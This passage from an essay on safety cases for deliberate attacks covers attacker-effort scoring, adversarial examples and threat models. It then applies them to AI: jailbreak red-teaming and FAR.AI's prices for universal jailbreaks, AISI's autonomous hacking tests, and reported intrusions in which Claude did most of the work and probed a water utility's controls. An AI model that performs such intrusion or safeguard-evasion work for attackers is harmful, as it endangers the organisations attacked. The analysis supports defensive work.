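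But path length is a crude measure of whether a network still works. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested it by simulating 40 areas of the power grid in eastern North America and a standard test network. In their model, an overloaded line disconnects and its current moves elsewhere. Because electricity follows the laws of circuits, the overload may appear several nodes away from a failed node rather than at its nearest neighbour.

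Attacks were still worse than accidents. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes. But even the random losses did damage, whereas Albert and colleagues had found them harmless. Removing the ten nodes that carried the least power caused a blackout of only 5%, so a badly informed attacker could do less damage than random failures.

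The most dangerous attack also depended on the measure. Attacking the nodes that lay on the most shortest paths looked worst when damage was measured by path length. Attacking the nodes with the most links looked worst when it was measured by the share of generators that each node could still reach. Attacking the nodes that carried the most power looked worst in the blackout model. In that model, many disturbances that cut less than 10% of the connections between nodes and generators led to very large blackouts. An engineer who relied on a map of the links might therefore fortify the wrong substations.

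Hines and colleagues also used a simplified model, but theirs includes the cascade that turns a local failure into a blackout. I take the two studies together to mean that the gap between accident and attack can range from negligible to enormous, depending on the system. Whoever writes a safety case has to estimate that gap with a model of how the harm actually happens.

### From errors in noise to attacks on image classifiers

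For image classifiers, mathematics links the accident rate to the existence of an attack. Researchers in the 2010s found that they could make classifiers fail by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that the classifiers' mistakes on randomly noisy pictures were enough to explain why such changes existed.

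Take a picture that the classifier gets right, and add a separate random amount to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is linear, a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, and the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is exactly

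−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution is below t, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability back to t. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

Suppose a colour picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three values each, or 150,528 values, each from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Let σ be 0.1, and suppose one noisy copy in a million causes an error. Φ⁻¹(10^−6) is about −4.75, so the nearest error is about 0.1 × 4.75, or 0.48, away. The noise has a typical length of σ times the square root of the number of values, which is about 39. The attacker therefore needs a change about 80 times smaller than the noise that almost never causes an error. Changing one pixel value in ten by a single brightness step, out of the usual 255, gives a change of length about 0.48.

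Only the direction that leads straight to the boundary matters. Random noise spreads over 150,528 directions, so it moves the picture only about 0.1 in that direction, while an attacker puts the whole change into it.

Reducing the accident rate hardly moves the error further away:

| Share of noisy copies that cause an error | Distance to the nearest error (linear classifier, σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|
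| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.70 |

If a developer reduces the rate of errors in noise from one in a million to one in a trillion, the change an attacker must make grows by less than 50%. A safety case would therefore show a huge improvement in the half on accidents but only a small one in the half on attacker effort.

Real classifiers are not linear, and the theorem that covers all classifiers is weaker. Under it, at least half of the *noisy* copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, but the original picture may be farther away. Ford and colleagues therefore measured the distance from original pictures to errors for several neural networks, and most results were close to the linear prediction. For a photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to the nearest picture that the network would label a miniature poodle was 0.246, and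 they found one at 0.189. For another picture, the predicted distance was 0.081, and they found an error at 0.159.

The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the error is to find. For these networks it was easy, because an attacker with access to the network could calculate which way to change each pixel. In other systems, an input that triggers the harm may exist while nobody has a practical way to find it, as Wu and Hilton's example of a cryptographic hash shows. Anyone who makes an attack-only claim about such a system has to argue from the difficulty of the search, since the error's rarity in random tests is no evidence that the search is difficult.

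Because errors in noise are linked to vulnerability to attack, reviewers can test some claims of resistance by measuring how often a classifier errs in random noise. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that seemed to work because they interfered with the standard search for errors. None of them reduced errors in noise, so this test could have shown their designers that the nearby errors were still there. The test isn't conclusive, because one network trained on handwritten digits became more resistant to small attacks without improving in noise. But it takes far less work than a thorough attack, so a developer who claims that a classifier resists attackers should also be able to show its error rate in noise.

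## Estimating the effort an attacker needs

In the crane's safety case, the author claims that an outsider with a programmable radio and the published manuals would need at least 30 days of expert work to start a hoist. Operating records can't support that figure, so the author needs a way to measure effort and a reason to believe the measurement.

### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers describe a system by how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) looked for an equivalent in security and concluded that time is rarely the right variable, since a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed measuring the effort attackers put in, which combines money, elapsed time, skill and experience. Effort also covers attacks whose success doesn't depend on how long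 they take. A bribe, for example, takes a moment to offer, but a bigger one is more likely to work. Effort also includes an attacker's practice on another copy of the system, which isn't counted in the target's operating time.

If E is the effort that the next breach will take, the counterpart of a reliability curve is

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the chance that the system is still unbreached after attackers have spent effort e. In the simplest version, each day of work has the same chance of success, and R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the average effort to a breach.

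Suppose m is 30 days for the crane. About 21% of attackers would succeed within a week, and 63% within 30 days. "Thirty days on average" is therefore a much weaker claim than "at least 30 days". For 95% of attackers to need more than 30 days, the average would have to be about 585 days.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that an attacker's chance of success stays constant over time. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their chance per day may fall as they run out of good ones. But they also learn from failed attempts, which can raise it. Someone who guesses a four-digit PIN without repeating herself has a 1 in 10,000 chance on the first guess and, after 9,000 failures, a 1 in 1,000 chance on the next. She could also sell her list of failed guesses to another attacker. These effects might cancel out, but Littlewood and colleagues left that to experiment.

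They were also unsure how to combine the effort of several attackers. The simple formula treats 100 people who each spend a day as equivalent to one person who spends 100 days. But if all 100 start by trying the same default password, together they test little more than one of them would alone. Some systems may also have no weakness within an attacker's reach, so R(e) never falls to zero, however much effort the attacker makes.

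In *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues followed up with two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward. Certification schemes and car makers use a points score, which is cruder.

### Adding up the points

The score comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products, which Common Criteria (2022), an international certification scheme, publishes as its own methodology. An evaluator rates five things that an attack requires, and a higher total means a harder attack. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, adapts the method and converts the total into a feasibility rating. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the points in its example table:

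| Factor | Points in ISO/SAE 21434 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | Six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | Multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Easy: 1 |
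| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | | 26 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The attack in the example therefore has very low feasibility. It needs experts from several fields and up to six months, but no secret documents or unusual tools. Under the Common Criteria definitions, "easy" access means less than a day with the target and fewer than ten samples of it. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack, and carrying it out.

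By contrast, *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack that scores only 8, so its feasibility is "high". The attack takes a proficient person (3) at most a week (1), with public knowledge (0), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and a laptop (0).

The numbers are conventions. Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them to the technology. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) notes that the automotive table is an example in an informative part of the standard, so a manufacturer can use a different one. The names of the bands also vary. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), an attack that scores 25 points or more in ISO/IEC 18045 requires "beyond high" attack potential. A safety case that reports a rating should identify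 the table it used.

The crane isn't a road vehicle, but it can be scored the same way. Thirty days of work gets 4 points and the need for an expert gets 6. The other factors get 0, because the manuals are public, anyone can stand outside the fence for as long as they like, and a programmable radio arguably counts as standard equipment. The total is 10, which makes the feasibility "high", the easiest of the four bands for an attacker, even though the safety case made the required effort sound like a substantial barrier.

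If the work took five weeks, the time would score 17 instead of 4, and the total would jump to 23, which is "low", skipping "medium". This happens because the automotive table gives the same score to anything between one month and six, whereas ISO/IEC 18045 raises the score with each additional month up to six. Few people can estimate a research project to within a week, so the author of a safety case should give the estimate in days and show the total on both sides of the one-month boundary.

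### Whose effort the score describes

One step that Breier and Hou score is disrupting a car's computer with an electromagnetic pulse while it checks its own software. The first person to do this needs months of experiments, and the step scores 27, or "very low". Someone who follows the published procedure on their own car or a spare unit they bought needs about a week, and the score drops to 11, or "high". The score would be 15 for a mechanic with temporary access and 21 for a stranger who has to remove and replace the unit unnoticed, so the same step against the same computer can get any of the four ratings.

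Breier and Hou recommend scoring the effort of an attacker who repeats a known attack, since a car stays on the road for more than a decade and attack methods spread in that time. The exception is an attack whose preparation has to be repeated for every unit. For the crane, this means that only the first attacker needs 30 days, so the claim lapses when somebody publishes an attack.

Two other example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 avoid these judgements but have a worse problem, because they rate every attack that requires physical access as "very low", so an open port and a well-protected chip get the same rating. Breier and Hou argue that such a rating is a claim about how well the hardware resists attack, whether or not anyone has checked. They assume no resistance until someone provides evidence of it, and for the most serious cases they accept only test results.

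Evidence about accidents can't show how much effort an attacker needs. Some safety-certified microcontrollers run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results to catch random faults. Breier and Hou cite research showing that even chips certified to the most demanding automotive safety level are susceptible to deliberately induced faults.

A high effort score for one route also doesn't protect a system if another route is easier. Breier and Hou reviewed ten published attacks on car components. Seven involved an interface for debugging, programming, diagnostics, start-up or updates, and four involved an attack on a cryptographic calculation. Before a safety case estimates the effort needed to break the crane's encryption, it should estimate the effort needed to get hold of the installer's laptop.

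The points leave out motivation. Common Criteria explains that a strong motive may make an attack more likely and lead the attacker to acquire more skill and equipment, but that motive is hard to translate into a probability except at the extremes. The score therefore describes what an attack requires, and somebody still has to decide which attackers the system must withstand. AI makes that decision harder because it can supply time and expertise that an attacker lacks.

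### Choosing the attacker in advance

Nuclear regulators decide which attackers a plant's sabotage analysis must consider. They set these out in a design basis threat, which describes the attackers' numbers, skills, weapons and inside help. The version the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2007 included well-trained attackers willing to kill or be killed, an insider who may help them, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact numbers and weapons are not public.

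The description doesn't include the probability of an attack, so a plant's operator has to show that it could defeat the attackers if they came. It can't justify doing without guards by arguing that such an attack happens once in 100,000 years. Regulators and operators can then argue about fences, response times and exercises, for which there is evidence, without first agreeing on how many people want to attack a reactor.

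Someone still has to decide how strong an attacker to assume, and cost affects that decision. An older US rule exempted nuclear plants from defending against attacks by enemies of the United States, because this was considered the government's job. So a plant that meets the design basis threat, the attack it is required to defend against, has not shown that it could stop a stronger attacker. The safety case can state this limit and name who is responsible for defending against anything stronger.

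The claim about the crane works the same way. The person outside the fence with a radio and the manuals is a small design basis threat, and the terminal's estimate of 30 days applies to that person. If the terminal later decides to consider a competitor who can buy a spare receiver and hire a team, it needs a new estimate.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Other analysts do assign a probability to the attack. A common formula for protecting American infrastructure is

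Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the expected loss if it does. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, Cox (2008) argues that this approach can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most.

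In an invented example, an owner has two substations, A and B. Each would lose 100 units in a successful attack, and an attack on either succeeds half the time. Analysts expect one attack and give it an 80% chance of hitting A. The owner has enough guards to cut the attack's chance of success to 10% at one substation, or to 30% at both.

| | Loss according to the formula | Loss if the attacker picks the weaker site |
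|---|---|---|
| No guards | 50 | 50 |
| All guards at A | 18 | 50 |
| Guards at both | 30 | 30 |

If the owner puts all the guards at A, an attacker who sees them will go to B, and the owner will have paid for them without reducing the loss. The formula still ranks this placement best because it keeps the 80% fixed.

Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer when they depend on each other. If a gate is open on one day in ten and an intruder comes on one day in ten, the product is 1%. But if the intruder comes on exactly the days when the gate is open, he gets in on 10% of days. The estimate can also change the probability of an attack, since attackers who learn that analysts consider a site an unlikely target have a reason to choose it.

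SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's alternative, a model with two levels. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the least bad result. In the table, the defender would compare the figures in the right-hand column and guard both sites.

One counterexample, even a toy one like this, is enough to refute the general claim that the formula ranks defences correctly. But supporters of the formula have fairly objected that toy examples don't show that the alternative would work for a whole country's infrastructure.

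Adversarial risk analysis, a branch of decision theory, addresses both sides' arguments by keeping the probabilities but deriving them from a model of the attacker's choice. The analyst estimates how likely each choice is, allowing for uncertainty about the attackers' aims, knowledge and resources. Suppose some attackers care only about A, perhaps for symbolic reasons, and the others pick the weaker site. Guarding only A then gives a smaller expected loss than guarding both if more than half of the attackers care only about A. This makes the disagreement easier to investigate, because intelligence analysts may know something about attackers' aims. The analysis still requires judgement, and a clever attacker may have options that the model omits.

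In its guidance on medical device cybersecurity, the US Food and Drug Administration focuses on exploitability, which is how readily somebody could use a weakness, because it considers the likelihood of a security incident impossible to quantify from historical data. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss a weakness in an infusion pump just because no hospital has reported an attack. The same rule would have helped with the American train brake link, which had no reported attacks but could be attacked with cheap hardware.

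A claim about harm that needs an adversary is better based on how easy an attack would be than on how likely one is. The probability of an attack is useful for deciding how to divide a budget, but multiplying it into the claim can let a low guess about attackers' motives hide an easy attack. If the safety case has to give a total rate of harm, it can show the total for several rates of attack and report the effort estimate beside them.

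### A safety case for AI misuse

A developer may know that its AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm, and rely on safeguards to prevent it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through how a hypothetical developer in this position could estimate risk from attackers' effort. The attackers it considers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

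The measurement starts with experts writing a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need. The developer then pays a red team to defeat the safeguards and get the model to fulfil these requests. For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards.

Some safeguards would disrupt this test. If the developer kept banning the testers' accounts, the testers would spend less time looking for weaknesses. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have lost one, and adds time to their curve to account for the ban. To measure how much time a ban should add, a separate team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer then combines the adjusted curves and extends them beyond the range of the test.

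The next step is the uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI adds. Without safeguards, a novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get through r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the evasion time from the red team's curves. The chance of success with safeguards is therefore the unsafeguarded chance, shifted later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

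Experts also estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (a), the damage a successful attempt causes (D), and how long people are willing to keep trying. Averaging p over those lengths of time gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, and multiplying by a and D gives the expected harm per year. The uplift is this figure minus the expected harm if nobody had deployed the AI.

To see how the parts interact, suppose that the safeguards double the time that every stage takes. All the figures are invented.

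| How long the novice keeps trying | Share of attempts | Success without the AI | Success with the AI, no safeguards | Success with the AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 40% | 0.3% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.27% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

With 10 attempts a year, the AI without safeguards would add about one success every three and a half years. The safeguards don't make any request impossible, but they reduce this to about one every 16 years because most people give up.

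Almost half of the remaining uplift comes from the 10% who keep going for a year. The red team doesn't measure how many such people exist. Experts estimate that number and the number of attempts, so the dispute about probabilities applies here too. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn against relying on its details. They would choose cautious values to account for the uncertainty, but note that too much caution would cause false alarms.

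Finally, the developer deploys the model only if the estimated uplift is below a threshold, T. Red-teaming continues after release because the public may find weaknesses that the testers missed. If the forecast for the coming month approaches T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call that month arbitrary, but they show how to check it. In a simulation with example values, all the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and the risk took three months to exceed T because a novice needs months to complete an attempt. Clymer and colleagues leave open the problem of harms that take only a few days to attempt, for which a month would be too slow.

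The structure is useful because it shows the assumptions behind the effort estimate, including that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers, that the requests are representative, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The argument covers only novices. Covering a group with trained specialists would require separate curves and perhaps a different kind of argument.

### What it costs to defeat current safeguards

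In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published prices for jailbreaking AI models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026). Its researchers tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an experienced tester had designed. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. To save money, they first ran each attack on 8 requests per field, then gave only the more successful ones longer tests of up to 72 requests.

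They then estimated what an attacker who follows a similar procedure would spend to find one universal jailbreak:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
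| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

"Over $14,200" means the researchers found no universal jailbreak. They used the rule of three to calculate a lower bound on the cost of finding one, if one exists. The bound is the same in all 12 places, so it evidently reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one safeguard. It can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to defeat than GPT-5.6 Sol.

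The low prices also depend on how they are calculated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, apparently the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $206 in the table allows for near-duplicates and for the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. That figure rises to $954 for an attacker who skips the cheap first test. The ranking of the models is more stable than the prices, and didn't change when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

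These figures cover only part of the cost of an attack. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude whatever else the harm requires, such as materials and laboratory work. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help. However, their automated grader missed 24% of the answers that human reviewers judged harmful, so some real prices may be lower.

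The attacker's skill makes a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks were universal in at least one field, compared with 385 of the 500 that the experienced tester designed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. A safety case based on the price of a random search therefore describes an attacker who has a budget but no expertise.

Clymer and colleagues' novice may have almost $30,000, enough to spend $14,200 twice, so even the best results in the table don't put a universal jailbreak beyond that novice's means. A dollar price also doesn't fit directly into the uplift model, whose input is the time spent on evasion for each number of requests. The price covers finding the jailbreak, so if the finder posts it online, the next user pays almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

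### When the red team fails

When a red team succeeds, its effort is an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs. If two experts start the hoist after 12 days, that result alone disproves the claim that an attack takes at least 30 days. A failed attempt does not prove a lower limit, because the team may not have tried an attack that would have worked.

Assuming that every day has the same chance of success, the rule of three gives a lower bound on the average effort an attacker needs. Thirty days of failed attacks on the crane support an average of at least 10 days, with 95% confidence. Supporting an average of at least 30 days takes 90 days of failed attacks. To show that 95% of attackers would need more than 30 days, the terminal would have to pay for about 1,750 days of failed expert work, such as 59 experts who each fail for a month.

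Even these figures are too optimistic if the experts think alike. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that an attacker's chance of success is constant, and the same doubt applies to testers. A team that has run out of ideas can fail for another 60 days without adding much evidence, while a newcomer with a different background might succeed in a morning. Sixty days of testing by new people therefore usually provide more evidence than another 60 by the same team.

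A failed attack is stronger evidence if the testers could have broken a weaker target. FAR.AI's tools found nothing in two models but found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two others, so broken tools can't explain the failure. However, Timm and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance and left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, though real attackers can use them. FAR.AI says that the first two models withstood the attacks it ran, but that this doesn't certify them as secure.

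The result also applies only to the version tested. In biology, 10 of the experienced tester's attacks were universal against Grok 4.3 and none were universal against Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model did the same or worse. A developer who reused the old estimate for Grok 4.5 would have underestimated the effort an attacker needs in biology and overestimated it in the fields where the newer model did worse.

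To justify a lower limit on the attacker's effort, a safety case needs a reason why the attack is hard, as well as a record of people who failed at it. A 64-bit authentication code on the crane's messages would be such a reason, because guessing the code takes far too long. This applies even to attackers with ideas the red team never had, as long as they have to guess. The red team would therefore do better to look for ways to avoid guessing, such as copying the key from a discarded remote or persuading an installer to pair a new remote.

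The safety case can then report what happened in terms that a reviewer can compare with the assumed attacker: "Three experts who had not worked on the crane spent 90 days in total on the current version. They had the manuals, two programmable radios and a spare receiver, but no key. They failed to start the hoist. They did not try to bribe anyone or enter the site."

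## How AI changes the effort estimate

The terminal's 30-day estimate assumes an expert working without help. Anyone can now use an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out long computer tasks on its own, so the author needs to reassess all five parts of the effort score: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment.

Evidence of how AI changes the effort an attack takes comes from tests and real attacks. Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards and leave the target undefended, so they measure ability under favourable conditions. Real attackers have to deal with defenders and refusals, but nobody repeats their attacks without AI to see how much longer they would have taken.

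### Elapsed time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of each of its hacking tasks by the time a human expert would need. It then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts this limit at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the limit was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than either trend predicted. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a nonprofit that takes similar measurements for software engineering.

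These tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI also stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps the models comparable but understates what they can do.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's newest test, which simulates a company's whole network, with stronger security than in earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 runs, which supports a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded.

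Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. A run that short scores 0 for elapsed time in the automotive table. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has $30,000, enough for about 178 such runs.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that helped the models. A mistake in the router's setup let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Nobody was watching the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. But AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) warns against comparing the fastest run, which took just over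 five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the network, because building a network is a different job from breaking into one.

Real attacks have sped up too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. Smith (2025) reports in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* that Anthropic estimated AI did 80% to 90% of the work. If AI did the same share of the 30 days of work in the crane example, the person would have three to six days left. This is only a rough guide, because some of Claude's work was useless. It sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret.

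A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described attacks between December 2025 and August 2026 in which individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel. Some breaches took two to three hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what is typical.

### Expertise

The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks at under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. That year a model also completed its first expert-level task, of a kind that can require ten years of experience. In the Zero Energy test, the Astra models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks.

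The clearest example of AI standing in for a specialist comes from cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

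HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found that way. Mythos Preview found one. One of its agents had considered the idea and dismissed it, but a second made it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions are still impractical, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security.

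The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on matters such as keeping track of ideas. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extended tools specialists already knew and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. This should worry anyone writing a safety case more than an attack that relied on new mathematics would, because many products have had far less expert attention than HAWK and may have weaknesses that existing tools can find.

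HAWK is also relevant to how much a failed red team can prove. Its reviewers found no good attack in two years, which looked like strong evidence, but they were all human experts with limited time. Their failure is weak evidence that an attacker would also fail if it had time to follow up the ideas they couldn't.

The people behind the real attacks often had modest credentials. Anthropic describes one French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and got inside at least 14. Two members of a group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates. None of the operations in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely new technique, and people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step of the operation.

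### An attempt on a water utility

The best-documented attempt to reach industrial controls with AI's help took place in January 2026. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes an intruder who had broken into the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. The intruder had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems and had not set out to attack one. While mapping the office network for the intruder, Claude found a server that connected the network to the plant's equipment and identified the server as a valuable target.

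Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and passwords specific to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the plant's controls. Dragos concludes that current models provide no new capabilities against industrial systems, but help intruders already inside an office network notice these systems. For a safety case, this means that an attacker's not knowing what a server is for no longer adds to the effort, although the password did in this attack.

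Models have done better in simulations. AISI's "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system with no active defenders. When The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* appeared, no model had completed the attack, and both leading models had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the control system. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

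### Knowledge, opportunity and equipment

Public knowledge already scores 0, so AI can reduce the knowledge score only for attacks that need restricted information, and it can do so when the product contains that information. The group that included the undergraduates used Claude to reverse-engineer the software of network appliances around the clock, and one of these workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month that were previously unknown. If a crane's safety case gives 3 points because the manufacturer shares the radio protocol only with installers, but anyone can buy a used receiver and extract its software, the score should probably be 0. AI can't work out a randomly chosen secret key by reading the software, so the attacker still has to steal the key or find a mistake in how the product stores or uses it.

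AI's effect on the window of opportunity depends on whether the attacker can work remotely. AI lets one person try many targets, and another criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. AI may also help intruders stay hidden, but the evidence is mixed. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. In the real attacks, however, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. AI makes little difference to physical access, because somebody still has to come within radio range of the crane or open the receiver's housing without a guard noticing.

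Equipment includes software, which AI has made cheap to produce. At the water utility, the intruder's main tool was a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote. But a bench for firing electromagnetic pulses at a chip, like the one used in the attack that Breier and Hou scored, costs as much as it did before.

The AI model is now a piece of equipment too, and its developer can make it harder to use. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can also download open-weight models and run them themselves, where the developer can't monitor them or ban their accounts. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at the time of its tests, trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months. An earlier comparison found a gap of 6 to 10 months. Safeguards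 on the leading models may therefore delay an attacker by some months, but a safety case shouldn't assume a longer delay.

### The attack that scored 26

The attack that scored 26 in the automotive table needed experts in several fields and up to six months. Suppose AI reduces this to one proficient person and one month. The table below applies this assumption to that attack and to a version that also requires difficult physical access and a bespoke tool.

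| Factor | Original attack | With AI | Needs access and a bespoke tool | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 26 | 8 | 42 | 24 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | Very low | Low |

AI lowers the effort estimate for each attack by 18 points. The original attack goes from the hardest band to the easiest, while the other moves by only one band.

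This is an illustration, because nobody has measured such a reduction for an attack on a car. The Zero Energy and HAWK results make such a reduction plausible for attacks that consist of software and mathematics. The feasibility rating depends heavily on the one-month boundary. If the work with AI took five weeks, the original attack would score 21 and rate "low". If it took a month but still needed several experts, the score would be 13, which is already "high".

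An author who doesn't want to guess how much AI helps can add up only the scores for knowledge, opportunity and equipment, the last three factors. This gives the score for an attacker whose AI supplies all the expertise and finishes within a day. The sum is 1 for the original attack and 17, or "medium", for the other. An attack keeps a rating of "very low" only if it scores at least 25 of the 30 possible points on these factors, and few attacks on ordinary industrial equipment would.

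The crane shows the opposite problem. Its attack scored 10, which is already "high", so the rating can't get worse. If AI let a proficient person do in a week what takes an expert 30 days, the score would fall to 4 and the rating would stay the same, but the claim of "at least 30 days" would be false.

### Where AI has made less difference

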